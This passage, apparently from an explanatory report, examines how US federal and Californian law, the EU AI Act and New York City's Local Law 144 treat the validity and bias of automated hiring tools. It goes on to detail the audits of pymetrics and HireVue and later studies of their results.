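The SIOP Principles also call for "a clear rationale" for why a score should relate to performance. Raghavan and colleagues apply this to machine learning tools that use enormous numbers of features. If an expert cannot explain why the cadence of someone's voice should predict job performance, the correlation may not last or may not hold for other applicants. Some psychologists would probably accept a strong, replicated correlation without a full explanation. A vendor that has neither would not meet the Principles,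 however they are interpreted.

These documents are hard to enforce. A court may consult them, and the Uniform Guidelines refer to the *Standards*, but an applicant cannot sue a vendor for departing from them. A software company without psychologists on staff might never have read them.

### What vendors did under these rules in 2019

The survey by Raghavan and colleagues gives some idea of how vendors responded to a legal duty that depends on adverse impact and a professional duty that nobody enforces. They began with 322 companies, mostly the best-funded recruiting start-ups on the business database Crunchbase, and narrowed them to 18 that sold algorithmic screening assessments in English and described them in enough detail. The table groups the 18 by what they said about bias on their websites in April 2019, and shows how many in each row also mentioned validation.

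| What the website said about bias | Vendors | Vendors that also mentioned validation |
|---|---|---|
| Named the four-fifths rule | 3 | 1 |
| Mentioned adverse impact or compliance, but not the rule | 4 | 2 |
| Mentioned bias in general terms | 8 | 2 |
| Nothing | 3 | 0 |

HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics were the three vendors that named the rule. Of these, only pymetrics published anything about validation, a small case study. HireVue promised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment" on its site, but the researchers found no information there about how the company had validated it. Good&Co was the most forthcoming vendor. It published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire, but no similar evidence for the algorithm that used the questionnaire to recommend candidates for "culture fit", although employers would act on those recommendations.

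Vendors' concrete claims about bias were all about equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and colleagues point out that once a vendor has adjusted a model to meet the rule, validating the model becomes "a business decision rather than a legal imperative". Clients could still demand validation because they want good employees.

They also suggest that the third step of a disparate impact case gives vendors a reason to reduce adverse impact. At that step, a worker can win by showing that a less harmful alternative existed. Finding one used to be difficult and expensive, but a vendor whose model has thousands of features can search through many versions cheaply. If one version has nearly the same accuracy and a smaller disparity, an employer that ignores it could be liable even if the version it uses is valid. So the law may encourage vendors to reduce adverse impact whether or not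 their tools are valid.

This is a plausible explanation of why vendors concentrated on selection rates, but a survey of websites cannot establish their motive. Half of the 18 vendors were based outside the United States, and many may have discussed bias because their customers were worried about it. The survey is more than seven years old, so it should not be used to describe what vendors disclose today.

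### Federal law in late 2026

The federal government is now trying to weaken disparate impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that liability without regard to intent pressures employers to make decisions by race.

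The opinion's account of the second step matters most for validity. The lawyers read "business necessity" to mean only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. They treat aptitude tests and other selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", and would impose liability only for arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". They conclude that the validation rules are unlawful. At the third step, they would also require the worker to prove that an alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account.

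On this reading, an employer could still lose for ranking applicants by the last digit of their phone number, if this somehow produced a disparity. It would probably win with a tool that scores tone of voice, since it is easy to give a plausible explanation of why tone of voice matters in sales. The employer would not need a validation study to show that the explanation is true. The original gap concerns tools without adverse impact, and the opinion would extend much the same treatment to tools that have adverse impact and merely sound relevant.

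Burrows replies that federal law already forbids only unjustified disparate impact, so an employer with a job-related test need not favour any group. She also argues that disparate impact law is one of the few legal incentives for vendors and employers to check that automated tools work. She is right, although the incentive operates only where there is a disparity. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that other former agency leaders think the presumption contradicts both Title VII and Supreme Court precedent. They have a good case, because Congress put the burden of proof on the employer in 1991, and presuming that every selection procedure is job-related comes close to shifting that burden back to the worker.

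The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not change the statute. It binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes, and workers can still sue under Title VII and state law. Courts may adopt the opinion's reasoning or ignore it.

As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have rescinded the Uniform Guidelines, despite Husch Blackwell's headline. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in the autumn that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. A separate proposal would remove the record-keeping requirements, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. The National Law Review quotes the EEOC as saying that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. If the EEOC rescinds the guidelines,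 the three steps will remain in the statute and *Griggs* and *Albemarle* will remain precedents, but the agency will no longer have an official account of what counts as proof of validity.

The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the federal personnel regulations on July 31, 2026. But NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures. That duty applies whether or not anyone has found adverse impact. Private employers have no equivalent duty under Title VII.

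### California

California has its own employment discrimination law, so the federal opinion does not bind its courts or regulators. State rules that took effect in October 2025 expressly apply that law to automated decision systems, including software that screens résumés, scores interviews or infers traits from games. If such a system has adverse impact, the employer must show that the system is job-related and consistent with business necessity. California's regulations adopted the federal Uniform Guidelines long before the current dispute, and a federal repeal would not by itself remove them from state law.

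California's 2025 rules do not require an employer to test for bias, but they make testing relevant to a claim or a defence. A court can consider the quality of the testing, how recent it was, and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to commission a bias audit. They have no comparable reason to commission a validation study if the audit comes out well, because they have to show that a tool is job-related only once it has been shown to have an adverse impact.

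PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that state legislators are advancing further transparency and testing requirements. It links these to a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers, which found that a widely used hiring platform recommended Black and Asian applicants less often. The researchers estimated that equal recommendation rates would have advanced about 40,000 more applications from those groups. Evidence like this could start a disparate impact case under Californian or federal law. The employer would then have to show that the recommendations predicted performance, which this evidence does not address.

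### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates hiring software as a product and lists systems for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires providers to design these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires them to examine their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. These duties apply even if every group passes at the same rate, so the Act as written does not have the gap in Title VII. The EU has postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

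The effect of these duties will depend on how "accuracy" is interpreted. Suppose a vendor trains a model to reproduce recruiters' ratings of recorded interviews, and the model's scores correlate at 0.8 with those ratings. The vendor could truthfully declare a high level of accuracy, but if the ratings barely predict job performance, an employer would be buying a poor test. A regulator that required accuracy for the tool's intended purpose, such as identifying good sales staff, would need something much closer to criterion-related evidence. Vendors of hiring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside body involved, so at first they will decide which interpretation to apply.

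The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidance extends it to job applicants. The legislators' explanation in the preamble is largely about validity. They cite serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies over time. They also mention the risk of discrimination, but the ban still applies to a system that produces equal selection rates.

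The ban is narrow, however. It covers a system that infers anxiety from someone's voice, but may not cover one that scores conscientiousness from the same recording, because conscientiousness is a personality trait rather than an emotion. It does not cover inferring emotion from a written transcript alone, because text is not biometric data. A vendor might therefore be able to keep much of its model and change what it claims to infer. Until December 2027, the Act's accuracy duties will not require the vendor to back up the new claim.

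## What does New York City's bias audit law check?

Local Law 144 requires New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare the tools' outcomes by sex and race every year, and to publish the results. The law sets no threshold for the results and doesn't require anyone to show that the scores relate to the job. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

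### Which tools and auditors qualify

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgement in screening candidates for jobs or promotion. The implementing rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) narrows this scope. The law applies only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their weights, so it doesn't cover a questionnaire that a psychologist weighted by hand. The employer's use of the output also has to meet one of three conditions: the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

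Suppose two employers buy the same video interview score. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision, and the résumé and a phone call 30% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. The second gives the score and the résumé 40% each and the call 20%, so it does not need an audit. Applicants cannot see these weights.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The rule requires no professional qualification, only that the auditor be capable of "objective and impartial judgment", so a firm with no expertise in testing can do the audit.

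### What the auditor calculates

If a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic category.

Many tools produce a score and leave the employer to set the pass mark. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scores above it (the "scoring rate"), and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The auditor can do this without knowing the employer's pass mark. But the method in effect assumes that about half of applicants pass, which usually makes differences between groups look smaller than they would under a stricter pass mark.

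The median can also miss a large difference. Suppose 50 men score 90 and 50 score 10, while 50 women score 60 and 50 score 40. Half of each sex scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews the top 50 scorers, all of them are men. In a comment listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits, warned the city about distributions with two peaks.

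DCWP's rule includes a worked example in which an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the Hispanic men, 75% score above the median, compared with 35% of white men and 25% of Asian women, whose impact ratio is 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could post these figures and keep using the tool. The rule does not require the employer to define culture fit or show that people who have it do the job better.

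The city took the audit's arithmetic from section 4 of the Uniform Guidelines but left out the Guidelines' requirement to validate a test that has adverse impact. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, DCWP confirms in its guidance that employers need not act on an audit's results, although ignoring a bad result could hurt them under other laws.

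### Where the data come from

An audit must normally use "historical data", meaning results from real use of the tool. This data can be pooled from several employers. An employer that has already used the tool may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data, and an employer that has never used the tool doesn't have to contribute any.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them, a problem that also affected the vendor pymetrics. If one employer passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 0.60. If the other employers in the pool pass 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.96, and every employer could publish that figure, including the first.

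If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use "test data" from any other source but must explain how the data were produced. The rule does not define "statistically significant". The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if the summary gives a reason, the group's size and its rate.

### What applicants can find out

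Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit's date, a summary of the results and the date it will start using the tool. The summary must explain the data and give each group's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It doesn't have to include the pass mark, the tool's reliability or any evidence of validity.

At least ten business days before using such a tool, an employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which "job qualifications and characteristics" the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

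### Who asked for more

DCWP proposed rules in September and December 2022 and took comments on both versions. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, made the most direct request for evidence of validity. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023), she asked the city to extend the audits of automated employment decision tools (AEDTs) to "interrogate whether the AEDTs work". She had helped test two personality tools and found their scores unstable.

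Stoyanovich also argued that the notices to candidates might matter more than the audits. She said a specific notice "will help get at the validity of predictions" and proposed a short standard label listing the factors behind a decision. The label would help with one part of validity, which is whether those factors are relevant to the job. For example, an applicant for a warehouse job who learns that a tool scores extraversion can ask why the job needs it. But the label would not show whether the tool measures extraversion accurately, which takes a study to determine. The final rule lets employers choose where to put the notice and does not define how specific the notice must be about the characteristics the tool uses.

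The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, also asked for clearer auditing standards that covered "factors beyond impact ratios", according to DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, focused on the definition of a covered tool. It predicted that employers would escape the law by describing any algorithm as one factor among many.

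Business groups mostly wanted a narrower law. The US Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to cover only tools that an employer relies on exclusively, and to drop the ban on auditors with employment or financial ties to the employer or vendor. It argued that third-party auditors have no universal standards or certification. This criticism was fair, but it hardly supports using less independent auditors. NYU Langone Health objected to the ten-day notice because it urgently needed nurses and had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year.

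A commenter who signed as Tim argued that a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds is biased and inaccurate, and that products measuring skills, personality and intelligence are "scientifically proven to predict job performance". He may well be right about recruiters, but the proposed audits would not have checked whether a given product measures what it claims to.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) kept the requirement that the auditor be independent and the narrow definition of "substantially assist". It added requirements to publish the size of each group and the number of people with missing data, but nothing on validity.

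### What employers published

The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so for *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They also used each audit they found to look for others by the same firm. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published any. Some employers had overwritten the first year's audit with the second.

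About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the source for the other 9%. In some audits that used test data, the applicants' scores came from a random number function in Python, so those audits provide no information about the tool.

When an audit used historical data, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained many identical figures, and the researchers think the reports probably drew on the same analyses. The rules allow this, but people applying to JetBlue may not be able to learn from its audit how its own applicants fared.

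Demographic data were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for a group if all x applicants with missing data belonged to it:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose 45 of 100 Black applicants pass and the highest group's rate is 50%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. The ratio would be 0.60 if all 50 were Black and failed, or 1.27 if they were all Black and passed. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure would be 28%.

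### How many audits fell below four-fifths?

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with earlier work by Wright and colleagues, who collected 13 distinct audit reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The other 4% is about 15 ratios, enough for every report to contain one.

A single low ratio is also weak evidence against a tool when the groups are small, because a New York audit compares up to 14 groups with whichever did best, and chance alone can produce a low ratio. If every applicant had a 50% chance of passing, the lowest of the 14 ratios would typically be about 0.71 with 100 people in each group and about 0.90 with 1,000. Chance differences among many groups may partly explain why all the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. They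 are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's.

Auditors also applied the formula inconsistently. The rule divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1, because the auditors had chosen some other group for comparison.

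### Employers that published nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The researchers argue that nobody outside the companies can know how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit may use no automated tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may be ignoring the law. They call this "null compliance".

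The same discretion could make the published results look better than those of the typical tool. An employer whose audit shows a large disparity has good reason to keep it private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) and note that a discrimination case could cost far more. They suggest that selective publication may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8.

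For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Several had struggled to get data from vendors, because the law binds only employers. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city prohibits this. One client with no data on sex had assumed a 50/50 split. One interviewee said of the sampling rules that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said they would not do so. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common these practices were, but they show that the rules did not prevent them.

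### Enforcement

DCWP relied on complaints, but applicants can rarely complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where DCWP had found one. A summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says DCWP had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Wright and colleagues had described the same difficulty.

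The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who took over DCWP this year, has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools.

The requirements do not appear to have changed. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still referred employers to the 2021 law and its rule. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which does not give employers a new duty. Better enforcement should therefore produce more audits of the same kind, with no more evidence about validity.

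### Do the audits certify tools?

The law does not provide for a certificate, a grade or a pass. An employer could comply fully while publishing strong evidence that its software is sexist or racist. Yet when the law took effect, news reports said that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist" (quoted in Gerchick and colleagues). Even critical coverage tends to assume that there is something to pass. The headline of an article on a Stanford study by Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, makes a sound point but still presents the audit as a test.

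Some vendors and auditors have made stronger claims. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that described its audit as "ensuring" that its screening features were not influenced by any biases, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed offered certification, but they certified only that the audit had been conducted properly. An employer could easily mistake that for approval of the tool.

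The law's defenders can reasonably reply that it is a narrow disclosure rule, never meant as a mark of quality. It preserves applicants' right to sue and the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights, to which DCWP refers claims of discrimination. On this view, the audit supplies figures and other laws determine whether they are acceptable. New York also has little power over vendors based elsewhere. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

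The city may have been wise not to set a pass mark, because a threshold of 0.8 with no check on validity would have rewarded vendors for adding noise to their scores. That is a weaker reason for not requiring disclosure of validity evidence. The city could have required employers to post whatever evidence they had, or to say they had none, without setting a standard for it.

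## What did the audits of pymetrics and HireVue examine?

In 2020, before New York passed its law, two vendors of hiring assessments each paid outsiders for an audit. Pymetrics scores applicants on how they play a set of games, and computer scientists at Northeastern University checked whether its software enforced the four-fifths rule. O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) looked for fairness problems in one use of HireVue's assessments, which combine recorded interviews with games. Neither audit tested whether the scores predict job performance, though HireVue also hired a psychologist to review its evidence of validity.

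### How pymetrics built a model

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes pymetrics' process as of 2020. An analyst from the company first asked the employer what the job involved and how it measured performance. The employer then picked high performers among its current staff in that role, typically 50 to 100 people, and had them play 12 games adapted from published psychological studies. The games, which can't be won or lost, measure how a person plays, and pymetrics interprets these measurements as traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability.

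Pymetrics compared the chosen employees with a sample of other players from its database of more than two million. The sample was meant to resemble likely applicants. A machine learning algorithm then searched for the combination of measurements that best separated the two groups. The code that the auditors examined used 64 measurements.

The fairness test used another sample from the database, usually more than 10,000 people who had stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group. pymetrics compared the groups' selection rates at two pass marks, the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. The software searched for a set of measurements that predicted well and kept every impact ratio above 0.8. If it found none, the analyst could reconsider with the employer which employees counted as high performers. Otherwise, pymetrics deployed the most predictive model that met this requirement.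 Employers saw applicants sorted into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended".

### What does such a model learn?

The model learns how an employer's chosen staff differ from other people in the database. For any one measurement, that difference has two parts:

best employees − database = (all employees in the role − database) + (best employees − all employees in the role)

Suppose a bank's analysts play 0.60 standard deviations more cautiously than people in the database, and its best analysts play 0.05 more cautiously than its analysts in general. The best analysts then differ from the database by 0.65, and the algorithm will probably treat caution as a strong sign of a good analyst. But only 0.05 of that difference reflects how the best analysts differ from their colleagues. The other 0.60 might exist because the bank's recruiters like cautious people, or because cautious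 people apply to banks.

The larger part may still be relevant to the job. If careless people make bad analysts, the bank may have hired few of them and lost those it did hire, so a comparison among current analysts would understate how much caution matters. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesize that applicants who resemble successful employees will do well. Testing this requires performance data on people with a range of scores, ideally applicants whom the employer scored first and hired later.

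Current employees can differ from the database for other reasons. They play with no job offer at stake, whereas many of the people in the database played as applicants, so a model could detect the effects of pressure. With 50 employees and 64 measurements, chance alone would make about three measurements differ significantly at the 5% level, even if the employees were a random sample of the database. Testing the model on people it was not trained on guards against chance differences, but not against the effects of pressure or of the bank's past hiring, which would also appear in the new data.

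The vendor's own terms could easily confuse an employer. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the final report by the auditors Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, quotes documentation in which pymetrics mentions "concurrent criterion-related validity metrics". The software's minimum standards covered accuracy, precision, recall and a similar statistic, which all describe how well a model sorts people into two classes. If the classes are the chosen employees and the database sample, as they were in training, a good figure means the model can tell those employees from the sample. It does not show that scores correlate with performance among people who do the job.

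### The Northeastern audit

Christo Wilson's team at Northeastern audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. They called it a cooperative audit because the company knew about it and gave them access to its code. The auditors asked five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as pymetrics' documents describe? | Yes, for men and women and for five racial and ethnic groups |
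| Do the models use demographic data as an input? | No, pymetrics uses these data only to test trained models |
| Can manipulated training data get a biased model past the test? | Not in any of the auditors' attempts |
| Are there safeguards against careless or malicious staff? | Yes, and the auditors judged them reasonable |
| Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the test? | Not enough to change the result |

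pymetrics gave the auditors unusually good access. They received the source code, internal manuals, the working files for seven completed models, and the data for one of those models. The company had selected five of the seven at random from recent work. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned. At the end, they watched one of its data scientists build and deploy a model to confirm that the company was using the code they had studied.

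Under the contract, pymetrics paid $104,465 to Northeastern University rather than to the researchers. According to Wilson and colleagues, all the money arrived before they delivered their findings. pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before publication but could not edit the report. The auditors wrote the final report alone. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the peer-reviewed paper, which reaches the same conclusions. These are good arrangements for a paid audit, and there is little reason to doubt the answers to the five questions.

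The pymetrics auditors found that the company's software did not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model, so pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. They also found that some racial groups had more missing data than others, and that pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players, which might suit some groups better than others. When the auditors filled the gaps in several other ways and retested a model, the impact ratios hardly changed, except at very strict pass marks.

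The test with manipulated data also bears on validity, although the auditors did not design it for that. They gave the software distorted groups of "high performers" to see whether it would release a biased model. Sometimes the software found no compliant model and stopped. At other times it produced a model that met the four-fifths rule despite the bad data. The auditors counted both outcomes as failed attacks, which is right for a question about bias. But the contract let them assemble these groups from pymetrics' reference population, for example by choosing only white men, who need not have had any job in common. If a group like that yielded a compliant model, that model passed the fairness test without learning anything about good performance in a job.

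### What the auditors left out

Wilson and colleagues state that they did not investigate whether pymetrics' games measure human capabilities, whether those capabilities "map to job performance", or whether another kind of assessment would be fairer or more accurate. They considered these questions beyond their abilities as computer scientists. They required their test models to meet pymetrics' minimum standards of prediction but did not evaluate those standards.

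The auditors also agreed with pymetrics in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. The contract defined fairness as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and a promise not to deploy any model that fell below it. In Fortune (2019), Frida Polli of pymetrics called the four-fifths rule a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and said that most common hiring practices fail it.

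The auditors also did not check what happened after deployment. pymetrics said that it retested each model on the people who actually applied and replaced any model that failed. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard. The retesting matters because the fairness sample consisted of earlier players who had volunteered their race and sex, and the auditors could not establish that these people resembled the applicants for any particular job.

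### What happened with real applicants

In 2023, Kassir and colleagues, researchers at pymetrics, published selection rates for many demographic groups and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US discrimination rules. They combined applications to all positions and employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study mentioned earlier in connection with California, used pymetrics data to examine each position separately. It covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics could not veto the results.

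When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they also found impact ratios well above 0.8, but the results for single positions were different. In the table, a position counts as having adverse impact if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions at once.

| Group | Selection rate, all applications | Impact ratio, all applications | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
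|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for adverse impact on Black applicants, out of 1,746 in total. Without the correction it would be 17.6%. About 26% of all applications from Black candidates went to those 82 positions. Adverse impact by sex was much less common, occurring against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

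Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the true figures could be different. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted, because they had to leave out positions where too few people answered. That is true of the number of affected positions, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the people who answered differed from those who didn't.

These results do not show that the Northeastern auditors made a mistake. The auditors examined the standard process in one summer, whereas the newer data cover four years and may include models that pymetrics customized for particular clients. A model can also meet the rule in a large reference sample but fail it among the applicants for one job. The auditors had raised this problem about the fairness sample, and it seems the most likely explanation for many of the 82 positions. The results also suggest that the later testing,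 which the auditors had not examined, either missed these disparities or caught them only after many people had applied.

Bommasani and colleagues did not measure validity either. They had no independent information about how good the applicants were or how well the models picked people who suited the jobs. The models for the 82 positions might therefore predict performance well or not at all, and nothing in the data suggests that the models for the other 690 were any more valid.

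The same uncertainty affects the study's other main finding, on people whom every model rejected. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of about 42% would have produced roughly 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, were recommended for none, again far more than chance would produce. The excess is partly because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days and some employers shared a model.

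One would expect repeated rejection if the games measure something arbitrary but stable, or if they measure ability well and some applicants have little of it. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 made-up applications to large US companies. The rejections were close to independent. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so even employers with excellent judgement would have had little reason to keep rejecting the same ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether pymetrics' repeated rejections were justified.

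### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book critical of algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) covers one use of HireVue's products, the ready-made assessments for students and other early-career applicants. The software scored each applicant on eight attributes, such as communication, dependability and cognitive ability, and ranked them. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

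The HireVue audit consisted mostly of structured conversations. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, groups that represent minority and neurodivergent candidates, and a fairness researcher how the assessments could fail and how those failures would affect them. It then arranged their answers in a grid and worked with HireVue on the most serious concerns. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It relied on HireVue's account of which improvements the company had made. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, although HireVue said it had placed no limits on access.

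Interviews with the people affected can turn up problems that selection rates don't show. For example, when a recording had too little content to score, HireVue set it aside for a person to assess. The audit prompted an analysis of these cases, and HireVue found that very short answers, such as "I don't know", came disproportionately from minority candidates. HireVue then began scoring short answers automatically, which closed the gap between groups in how often a human had to step in. It said it had first checked that its training data contained enough short answers for accurate scoring. Whether the change helped candidates depends on that accuracy, because a low automatic score could well be worse for them than a human reviewer.

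On validity, ORCAA asked only whether the models accurately predicted the scores that trained human raters would have given, or that candidates would have got on psychometric tests. It said they did, but gave no figures. This is useful evidence that the software does what its developers trained it to do. ORCAA did not investigate whether the raters' judgements and the tests predict performance in an employer's own jobs, which the employer also needs to know. It also left out HireVue's custom assessments, which would have been the most natural ones to check against performance data because the company built them to predict outcomes such as sales or performance reviews.

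### How HireVue described the result

HireVue (2021) announced the audit in a press release on January 12, 2021. The company quoted ORCAA's conclusion, including the words about fairness and bias, and said that ORCAA had audited "a representative use case". But ORCAA wrote in its report that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that it had encouraged the company to choose a challenging one.

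Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. Both descriptions could be partly right, since the questions and games may have been typical even if automatically rejecting the lowest-ranked people was not. Still, the press release would have misled readers about how widely the auditors thought their findings applied.

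According to The Markup, articles in Fast Company, VentureBeat and MIT Technology Review accused HireVue of mischaracterizing the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, called ORCAA's analysis very thoughtful but said that using it as marketing undermined "the legitimacy of the whole field". HireVue replied that it had published the full report and that its press release had specified the scenario. That is a fair reply to the charge of secrecy, since anyone could check the press release against the report, as journalists did, but it does not justify the word "representative".

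### The end of facial analysis

The same press release said that HireVue had stopped analysing candidates' faces in new assessments in early 2020, before the audit began. The company still recorded video. It removed visual features from older models as each came up for annual review, so it may have scored some candidates on their facial movements after the decision.

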